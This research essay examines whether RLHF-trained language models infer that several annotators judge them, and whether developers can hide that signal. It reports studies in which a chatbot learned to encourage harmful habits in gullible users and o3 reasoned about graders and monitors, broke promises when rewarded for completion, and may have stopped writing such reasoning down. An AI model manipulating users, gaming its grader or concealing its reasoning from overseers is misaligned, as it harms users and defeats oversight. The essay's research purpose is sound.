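Rubrics could also create false signs of several people. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that machine-written rubrics often omit relevant criteria, count overlapping ones more than once, or reward the opposite of what people prefer. If the rubric for one prompt penalised long answers and the rubric for a similar prompt rewarded them, the policy would be scored as if by two annotators with different tastes. Rubrics written by several human experts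 could produce the same pattern, but it would then reflect real differences between people, since each expert's habits would recur across the prompts they wrote criteria for. A policy that detected several standards in its reward would still have to work out whether they came from people, models or errors in the rubrics.

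## Do trained models infer that several people are judging them?

A trained model could reflect the people behind its reward in three ways. It might behave differently depending on who will judge an output. Its activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text, might contain information about annotators or groups of them. When asked who judged it, its answer might be that several people did.

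Each of these needs its own evidence, because each can occur without the others. If different contractors judged answers about tax and cooking, a policy might learn to write briefly about tax and at length about cooking without representing any contractor. A model that has read about RLHF might correctly state that many people judged it, even if its own reward had no influence on that answer.

Researchers have produced the behaviour in simulations, but the evidence on the other two is only indirect. No published study appears to have searched the activations of an ordinary reward model or policy for annotator groups, or tested whether a model can work out from its reward that several people are judging it.

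### Behaviour that depends on the judge

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on ratings from simulated users, who therefore served as the annotators. In the main experiment, the model played a therapy chatbot, and each user described a harmful habit such as gambling or smoking. Most users gave high ratings to sound advice. A minority, whom the paper calls gameable, gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit.

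Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They never told it that there were two kinds of user. But each conversation began with notes on the user's age, job, history and character traits, presented as the chatbot's memory. From these notes, gameable users seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed to make their own decisions.

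Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. No opening appeared twice in training, so it couldn't have memorised individuals and had to pick up traits that gameable users shared. The selection of examples may have helped. If the selection pooled all users' conversations and every gameable user's conversation reached the top sixteenth, that 2% would supply about a third of the good examples.

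Notes about gullibility might seem to give the answer away, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable:

| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour (red for gameable users, blue for the others) | The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with notes about gullibility |
| Subtle differences in the first message, with no notes | It struggled to tell users apart after one message but not after two |
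| Only what they wrote later in the conversation | It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others |

The last row shows that a policy can identify a type of judge from the conversation alone, though with many mistakes. For the colour result, the policy doesn't need to represent that people judge by different standards, because a rule such as "encourage people who like red" is enough to earn a high reward.

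The researchers also trained a version in which 10% of users were gameable, and had it write out its reasoning before replying. When a gameable user asked about taking methamphetamine to get through the working week, the model wrote that it had to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". When challenged about its behaviour, it sometimes said that it tailored its answers to the user. These statements come close to explicitly describing different judges, but they are weak evidence because the instructions pressed the model to keep explaining its motives, and the researchers warn that written reasoning may not match the process that produced the reply.

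Ordinary RLHF gives a policy much less evidence about individual annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on average. The main exception is when annotators chat with the model, as they did for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, because their messages reveal something about them. Even then, a pooled reward model would merge their judgments into one score, whereas the simulation used each user's own rating in training.

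### Looking for annotators inside a model

Some models represent annotators because their designers built them to. Variational preference learning, for example, computes a vector for each annotator from that person's answers. It is harder to tell whether an ordinary model develops such a representation without being designed to.

Researchers usually look for information in a network with a probe, a simple model trained to predict something from the network's activations. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* uses probes to estimate, from a fine-tuned model's activations, what feedback an output would have received. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examines a reward model trained on 400,000 comparisons and measures how close its activations are to those typical of preferences such as harmlessness. For example, the activations for "How to make a pipe bomb?"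 are close to those typical of harmlessness. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) finds that a simple probe can predict a model's own preferences from its activations, even in early layers. All three studies test for an output's value or the reasons for it, and none tests whether the model represents who judged it.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) comes closer. It trains a reward model to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, and compares the predictions with scores from several people in HelpSteer2, including the pairs with high disagreement. The more the annotators disagreed, the more often the predicted distribution had several peaks. Such a model has learned which responses split opinion into groups. But the peaks for one response aren't linked to the peaks for another, so they don't show whether the same people are in the same group each time.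 One person switching between two standards could also produce two peaks.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) connected preferences to people, but in the data rather than in a trained model. They took the difference between the text embeddings of two responses, where an embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text's content. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that redescribes such a list as a few active features, which people can often name. For each of seven preference datasets, the autoencoder learned 32 features, such as "uses emojis", with about four active in a typical pair.

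Of the response features studied in the Community Alignment dataset, the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists divided annotators the most by far. Paragraphs lowered a response's predicted win rate by 48 percentage points overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred them. That estimate comes from a normal distribution fitted to the annotators' tastes, not from a count of people. Estimating each annotator's taste for paragraphs from up to 16 of their conversations improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1%.

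So real preference data can contain a minority with a consistent taste, which becomes visible when each annotator's answers are linked. But the study doesn't show that a reward model trained on the same choices would represent that minority. Movva and colleagues used annotator records that ordinary reward models never receive, and their embeddings came from a general-purpose model that wasn't trained on these comparisons.

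If one group of annotators judged mostly medical prompts and another mostly poems, a probe of the reward model could tell the groups apart just by recognising the topic. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) faced a similar problem with annotators' written explanations, whose embeddings mostly reflected the item being discussed. The researchers therefore shuffled the annotator labels among the four explanations for each item, 5,000 times. The real annotators differed in writing style much more than the shuffled ones did, so differences between items could not explain the result. The same shuffle would work for a probe of a reward model.

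### Stating a fact that no example contains

To infer that several people judged it, a model would have to combine evidence from many training examples, because the conclusion doesn't appear in any one of them. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) showed that language models could combine examples this way in simple cases. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". When they later asked the model which city this was, without showing it the distances again, it answered correctly (Paris, in the paper's example) 56% of the time on average.

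The coin task is closer to learning from noisy judgments. The researchers fine-tuned models on the results of individual flips of named coins, then asked about each coin's bias. In one test, a coin landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a few examples would not be enough. The models often chose the wrong bias, but those trained on the 80% coin assigned a higher probability to "0.8" than those trained on the 70% coin. The researchers could use these probabilities to identify the training coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

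This shows that a model can learn an average from scattered results and report something about it. Single flips, like anonymous comparisons, reveal only the average, so the result doesn't show that a model can detect several sources.

In the mixture-of-functions task, the data did have more than one source. The researchers picked two of five simple functions, such as x − 1 and 3x. Each training document listed three inputs with the outputs that one of the two functions gave for them, and nothing named the function or mentioned that there were two. One document might pair 76 with 75 and 45 with 44, while another paired −26 with −78 and 93 with 279. Each model trained on 6,000 such documents.

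GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked afterwards to pick the correct pair of functions from a list, it did poorly, though better than the baseline. It also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were. So a model can learn to imitate two sources very well without being good at identifying them.

Detecting several annotators would be harder in some respects. Annotators make errors, and the functions did not. The three outputs in each document also came from the same function, which linked them. Without that link, the model could still have learned that −9 sometimes gives −10 and sometimes −27, but not whether those outputs came from one source that varied or from two sources.

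The models also learned by predicting the outputs. A reward model similarly learns by predicting annotators' choices, but a policy in reinforcement learning never has to predict its reward.

These experiments used old models, so their modest results are weak evidence of what current models can do. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both were given. The researchers suggest that the ability may improve with scale, but caution that the two models may also have differed in design and fine-tuning method.

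### Reasoning about graders

Newer models sometimes reason about whatever scores them. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that this reasoning became more common in o3, one of its reasoning models, during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. The model speculated about hidden tests, monitors and how an environment might calculate its score. It also increasingly used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the task.

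OpenAI gives no sign that the model used a plural such as "watchers" because it had inferred that several people were judging it. The same transcripts use "they" for whoever might be monitoring, as people do when they have no particular number in mind.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

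For a version of o3 from late in this training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. An earlier version showed a much smaller gap, 40% versus 24%. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more responsive to what it believed about its grader. None of these versions had gone through safety training.

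A model can therefore act on a belief about its judge, but the researchers planted that belief through documents, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn about its judge from reward. The judge was also a single automated process. In separate tests, the two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but Højmark and colleagues don't report any transcript that described several people with different tastes.

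Such descriptions may well be rare. Without a cue like the therapy chatbot's, varying scores only push a policy towards whatever scores best on average. Training therefore gives it no incentive to find out whether several people gave the scores.

The absence of written reasoning about oversight is also inconclusive. In one of OpenAI's test environments that may tempt a model to falsify a log, such reasoning appeared in 54.9% of samples late in capabilities training and in 2.7% of samples from the released model. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.

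### What a model has already read

If someone asks a chatbot whether several people judged its answers during training, the reply will probably be yes. That reply is no evidence that the chatbot learned this from its reward, because its training text includes papers, news stories and company announcements about RLHF, many of which mention teams of annotators. A model trained on one person's judgments could give the same reply.

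Models can also be wrong about who is judging them, in ways that suggest the influence of text they were trained on. OpenAI found that o3 mentioned "Redwood", apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI" in five tests for deceptive behaviour. The model seemed to use the name for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. A model that associates tests with Redwood because of text it was trained on could associate rewards with crowds of annotators for the same reason.

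Asking a model for details wouldn't solve the problem. It might correctly state that its annotators disagreed about the length of answers, but it could have learned that from the many texts on the subject. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tests how well language models predict where annotators will disagree. Models trained with RLHF predicted better when they wrote out their reasoning first, but the kind of reasoning that models learn from automatically checked answers made predictions worse on the items where people varied most. These results concern how models use their knowledge of human disagreement, and don't show that this knowledge came from a reward.

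To separate inference from reading, researchers need to change the annotators while keeping everything the model has read the same.

### A proposed test

The experiment proposed here would fine-tune copies of one language model on four sets of judgments with the same pooled results, then check whether the copies' outputs describe the source of the judgments differently.

Each example would show two short passages, one mentioning a river and the other a hill, and indicate which one the judge preferred. The choice is trivial so that the model's earlier training gives it little reason to expect people to disagree about it. Every set would contain 20,000 comparisons, with the river passage preferred in exactly 60% of them. Each comparison would also carry one of 100 arbitrary codes, such as "K7", which nothing in the data explains.

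In one set, a single noisy judge makes all the choices, and the codes are random. In another, each code stands for one person, and 60 of these people always choose the river while the other 40 always choose the hill. The codes therefore link each person's answers. The remaining two sets are copies of these with the codes shuffled among the comparisons, which breaks any link but leaves every choice unchanged. The table shows how often two answers with the same code would agree:

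| Source of the choices | Original codes | Shuffled codes |
|---|---|---|
| One judge who chooses the river 60% of the time | 52% | 52% |
| 60 people who always choose the river and 40 who always choose the hill | 100% | 52% |

Three of the four sets are statistically identical, so a model has no basis for treating them differently. Only the divided population with its original codes contains evidence of more than one standard. A researcher could also remove the codes, which should again make the two sources give the same results.

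After training, the researcher would ask each model whether the choices came from one standard or several. If the models answered "several" 90% of the time regardless of which of the four sets they were trained on, the answer would reflect their other training text or the wording of the question. If the rate were 90% for the three identical sets and 98% for the fourth, the extra eight points would have to come from the link between answers. Each set would need many training runs because individual models vary by chance.

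A rate that starts near 100% would have little room to rise. The researcher could lower it by using the method of Højmark and colleagues to first fine-tune every copy on documents stating that one person with one standard made all the judgments. If only the models trained on the fourth set then contradicted the documents, that would be strong evidence that they had inferred the presence of several judges from the data.

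A researcher could use the same models to test for an internal representation of the two groups. The researcher would train a probe on activations from 80 of the codes to predict whether a code belongs to the river group or the hill group, then test it on the other 20. A probe that had only memorised codes would fail on the new ones, so success would mean that the model represents group membership in a form shared across codes. As a control, a probe trained on shuffled codes should do no better than chance.

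Testing a policy would require reinforcement learning. The prompt would contain a code, the policy would write a passage, and the judge behind that code would score it. The reward would have to be that judge's own score instead of a pooled one. With the original codes, a policy could learn to write about rivers for some codes and hills for others. If it did so but still answered "one standard", it would be behaving differently for different judges without being able to say so.

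Even a clear positive result could show only that a model detects several standards, because one judge with changing standards could produce the same data, as with answers linked only within a session. If the model attributes those standards to several people, that attribution must come from its general knowledge.

Real training data rarely contain links as strong as these codes, so the experiment should also include weaker ones. If the researcher replaced half of the codes in the divided population's set with random ones, two answers with the same code would agree 64% of the time instead of 100%. Repeating the experiment with more and more random codes would show how weak a link models can still detect.

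## Can the signal be hidden, and what would that cost?

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant call for more work on safe AI systems that contain no models of humans. Their definition of a human model covers anything a system learns in order to predict or imitate people, including what people approve of. They don't discuss disagreement between annotators, but a system trained on a reward that revealed it would learn that people judge by different standards, and perhaps what those standards are. A developer who accepted their argument would want to remove that signal.

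### Reasons to avoid human models

Their first reason is that people can check an AI system's work more reliably if the system knows little about people. Suppose such a system designs a public transport network for a new city, and people inspect the plan before anyone builds it. If the plan looks good to the inspectors, it probably is good. But a system that has learned what people approve of may have fitted the plan to the inspectors' blind spots, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

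Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If inspectors reject a plan and the developers adjust the system until its plans look right, this selects for systems that pass inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside training, which acts far more often.

They also worry that if a programming error reversed the sign of the objective, a system built to satisfy human preferences would do more harm than one built to solve puzzles. A good psychological model of people would also make it easier for a faulty system to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues saw this on a small scale when the therapy chatbot they trained learned which users rewarded harmful advice and gave it mostly to them. But the chatbot needed only a rule about favourite colours to do this, so a system can exploit its judges while knowing very little about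 them.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a debate in which Rohin Shah of DeepMind argued against avoiding human models. His main objection was that avoiding them means giving up human oversight of how a system reasons, because a system learns about the people who judge its reasoning. Both speakers accepted that feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, while feedback on the process can't.

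Shah also argued that the task matters more than the source of the feedback. For a physics system, he guessed that judging the process would multiply the information about humans by ten, a number he said he had made up. For a marketing system, he guessed it would add about 1%, because marketing already requires an understanding of people.

Garrabrant's reply depends on what overseers can detect. He thought they might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but had little hope that they could tell whether a system thinking about people was helping or manipulating them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and neither had evidence that could settle the disagreement.

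### What a system trained on text already knows

A language model learns about people from text before it receives any reward. Removing every trace of the annotators from its reward would hide what these particular annotators wanted, but the model would already have learned from text that people disagree about religion and the proper length of an answer. Kumar and Garrabrant expect human models to be much less likely in a system trained in a computer-generated virtual environment than in one trained on human text and video.

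Their argument therefore applies mainly to narrow systems trained without such material. In the debate, Garrabrant and Shah mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and programs that play Go. A more ambitious proposal, called STEM AI, would train a powerful system only on science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it models nothing else. Such a system might help cure diseases, but it couldn't help with research on aligning AI with human values, because its safety would depend on not modeling humans. Even the problems it was trained on would carry some information about the people who chose them.

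Systems that play Go or predict protein shapes also have few annotators to hide, because a game of Go has a winner and a laboratory can measure a protein's shape. Hiding annotators would matter most for a system between these and a chatbot, such as a chemistry system that is trained without ordinary text but relies on chemists to compare its proposals.

The developer of a language model might still have the more modest aim of stopping the policy from learning how its judges differ and tailoring its output to the most lenient. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) considers a related idea, hiding facts about people so that answering honestly is easier for a model than predicting what a person would say. It concludes that this probably isn't a good solution. Anything people have made reveals something about how they think, and safety would depend on hiding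 a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system.

The essay also explains why it is hard to check that the facts are hidden. A developer could train a second model to extract them from the first model's activations, but success would mean little if the second model had already learned them, and nobody can repeat the training in a world where humans are different. This is less of a problem for annotators, because a developer can repeat the training with a different pool of people, or with shuffled codes as the previous section proposed, and test whether the second model can identify which version it is examining. If it can't, it may be too weak to find what the first model has learned.

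### Breaking the links between answers

Deleting annotators' names is easy but often leaves their answers linked to each other. In the InstructGPT data, for example, comparisons with the same prompt usually came from one annotator. Shuffling the batches wouldn't hide this, because a learner could regroup the comparisons by prompt. Shuffling would also bring back the overfitting described earlier. Using only one comparison from each ranking would break this link, but would discard up to 35 out of 36 comparisons. When annotators write their own prompts, their interests and style can also link their answers.

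If each person answers only one question, no two answers can be linked to the same person, even with names attached. But collecting one comparison for each of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts would then require about 33,000 people, and OpenAI employed about 40.

Removing all the links also limits what the developer can learn. In general, the developer can't learn the average reward from anonymous data. Even under the assumptions that let Ge and colleagues avoid this problem, one comparison per person can't show how unequally an output benefits different people.

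For example, suppose a very short answer is worth 2 to people who like brevity, −2 to people who dislike it, and 0 to people who care only about warmth. An ordinary answer is worth 0 to everyone. Two populations could look like this:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Like brevity | 60% | 80% |
| Dislike brevity | 0% | 20% |
| Like warmth | 20% | 0% |
| Dislike warmth | 20% | 0% |
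| Average reward of the very short answer | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation of its reward | 0.98 | 1.6 |
| Average minus standard deviation | 0.22 | −0.4 |

In both populations, 80% of people choose the shorter of any two answers, because the people who care about warmth cancel each other out. (This assumes that people choose at random between answers that don't differ in anything they care about.) One comparison per person therefore can't distinguish the populations, although only the second contains people who dislike brevity.

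The last row shows a version of what Ge and colleagues call risk-adjusted welfare, which penalises outputs that some people like much more than others do. By this measure, the very short answer is better than the ordinary one for the first population and worse for the second. To protect the 20%, a developer would need a second judgement from each person, or a single judgement that also recorded how strong the preference was.

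### Removing the split

Another approach is to ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which hides the size of the split. If 60% of the population prefers A to B and 101 randomly chosen annotators vote, A wins about 98% of the time, and the fitted reward difference rises from 0.4 to nearly 4. The reward then looks like that of one very decisive person, and the 40% who prefer B have almost no influence on it.

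Majority labels can also make several people easier to detect. In the earlier example of three equal groups with circular majorities, two thirds of annotators prefer the more popular option in each pair. If three random annotators vote on each pair, that option wins 74% of the time. Across the three pairs, these probabilities add up to 2.22, above the limit of 2 for consistent rankings. A learner that knew about majority voting could infer that the votes came from conflicting rankings, although one changeable person could have cast them all.

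Keeping only unanimous answers works better, provided that every annotator type judges every pair. As explained earlier, these answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the sum of the types' rewards, which for n equally common types is n times the average. Proposition 6.1 of Shirali and colleagues therefore gives each unanimous comparison a loss of

−log σ(n × h)

where σ is the logistic function and h is the difference between the rewards that the policy implies for the chosen and rejected outputs, calculated as in direct preference optimisation. Comparisons on which the types disagree add nothing. The factor n makes the policy learn the average reward instead of the sum. With unlimited data from annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model, minimising this loss finds the best policy for the average reward.

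This filter can help a minority even though it discards every open disagreement. In the earlier example, 10% of annotators found output B offensive, but B won about 56% of the pooled answers. If these annotators make up ten equally common types, B wins only 0.25% of the unanimous answers, because the objecting type almost never joins the others in choosing it. But in rounds with one answer from each type, all ten agree only about once in 6,400 rounds, so the developer would need to collect about 64,000 answers for each unanimous answer.

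The result also depends on which annotators have to agree. Suppose the developer instead asks two random annotators and keeps only the answers on which they agree. In the circular example, both choose a over b four ninths of the time and both choose b over a one ninth of the time, so the majority's share rises from 67% to 80%. This strengthens the cycle and reduces the minority's influence. To hide the disagreement from the policy by filtering for agreement, the developer must first find out which types of annotator exist and who belongs to each, which usually requires linked answers.

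This waste is hard to avoid with more than three types, because any reliable direct loss must then ignore disagreements, as noted earlier. The proof (Theorem 6.2) covers losses that depend on the prompt and outputs only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign. Roughly, the difficulty arises because the rate of disagreement depends on how far apart the types' rewards are, while the best policy depends only on their average. For example, two types with reward differences of 2 and 0 agree half the time and two with differences of 6 and −4 agree 2% of the time, but both pairs average 1.

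Shirali and colleagues' test with three simulated types used Llama-3-8B and the prompts and responses in HH-RLHF. For the ordinary methods, a randomly chosen type labelled each pair. For the new loss, the researchers redrew the three types' answers until all three agreed. They then measured how often the results ranked test pairs in the same order as the true average reward:

| | Ordinary training | Training on unanimous labels |
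|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The gain is 4.3 percentage points in both cases. But redrawing the answers gave every pair a unanimous label, so the test left out the method's main drawback, which is losing the disputed pairs. The test also used at least three simulated answers per pair, while ordinary training used one. With real annotators, the developer would have to pay for all those answers, including the ones for pairs it discards.

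Those missing pairs could also reveal disagreement. If few comparisons about religion remained after filtering, a learner that assumed an even spread of topics might infer that people had disagreed about religion. Training personal reward models, averaging them and relabelling all the pairs would leave no such gaps. Shirali and colleagues recommend this because it uses all the data, but it requires a separate reward model for each type.

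### One judge, or no judge

Using a single annotator would remove disagreement between people, but every answer in the dataset would then come from the same person. A policy could learn that person's tastes and blind spots in more detail than it could learn those of any one member of a crowd. This may be worse than having many annotators if the concern is that systems will fit their outputs to the inspector. The annotator's standards could also shift between sessions, which would leave much the same traces as having several annotators. Ranking the outputs for InstructGPT's prompts would take one person about 550 hours at a rate of one prompt a minute.

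Freedman objects to relying on any single annotator or set of values because that risks over-representing dominant groups. Freedman also suggests, without testing it, that a jury of varied reward models may be harder to exploit, since an output that exploits one model's quirks could score poorly with the others.

A program that checks results removes more of the human signal than any of these methods. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some alignment techniques could work with an algorithm in place of human feedback. A program can check a proof without anyone's taste affecting the score, though somebody still chose the theorem. But most qualities that annotators judge, such as tone and tact, can't be checked by a program.

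A written rubric covers more of those qualities and keeps more of its writers' standards. It turns their disagreements into a fixed list of criteria. If developers also use it to grade the steps of an argument, they are giving feedback on the process, which Garrabrant and Shah agreed can't be free of information about humans. Written objectives also tend to leave out things people care about, so a developer who replaces annotators with a rubric may lose preferences nobody thought to write down.

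### Representing minorities without exposing them

Other researchers want to use disagreement more, so that a system serves people outside the majority. Freedman argues that developers should combine preferences by an explicit rule that people can inspect and dispute, instead of leaving this to a reward model trained on pooled answers. This requires linked data, so it conflicts with deleting the links at collection. Without the links, nobody can check later whether a minority consistently lost.

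A developer can model annotators separately and still hide them from the policy. The developer records which answers came from the same annotator, fits a reward to each annotator, and combines the rewards into a single score per output. The policy trains only on that score. The rule for combining rewards could be the average, the average minus a penalty for inequality, or one that gives disadvantaged people extra weight. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of rule as a social and political question rather than a purely technical one.

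Freedman's design keeps the disagreement outside the policy. A language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, in which adding a near-copy of an existing candidate doesn't change the result. Language models often produce clusters of similar answers, which would split the vote under other rules. The model that writes the candidates doesn't need to learn who is on the jury. But in Freedman's demonstration, which used simulated annotators, the model had to write answers that varied along moral dimensions, so it needed a general understanding of human values. The design can therefore hide particular annotators, but it wouldn't suit a system meant to have no models of humans.

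Hiding the signal is harder if the developer wants to personalise answers. A policy that gives short answers to one group and long answers to another has to distinguish the groups. A developer could instead use a separate component to select among the policy's answers for each user, as the jury does for a whole population. The policy would still learn about the groups if the developer trained it on the selected answers together with clues about the users, or if it had access to the linked data or the personal reward models. Developers who let an AI system work on its own training code would have to block its access to that data and those models.
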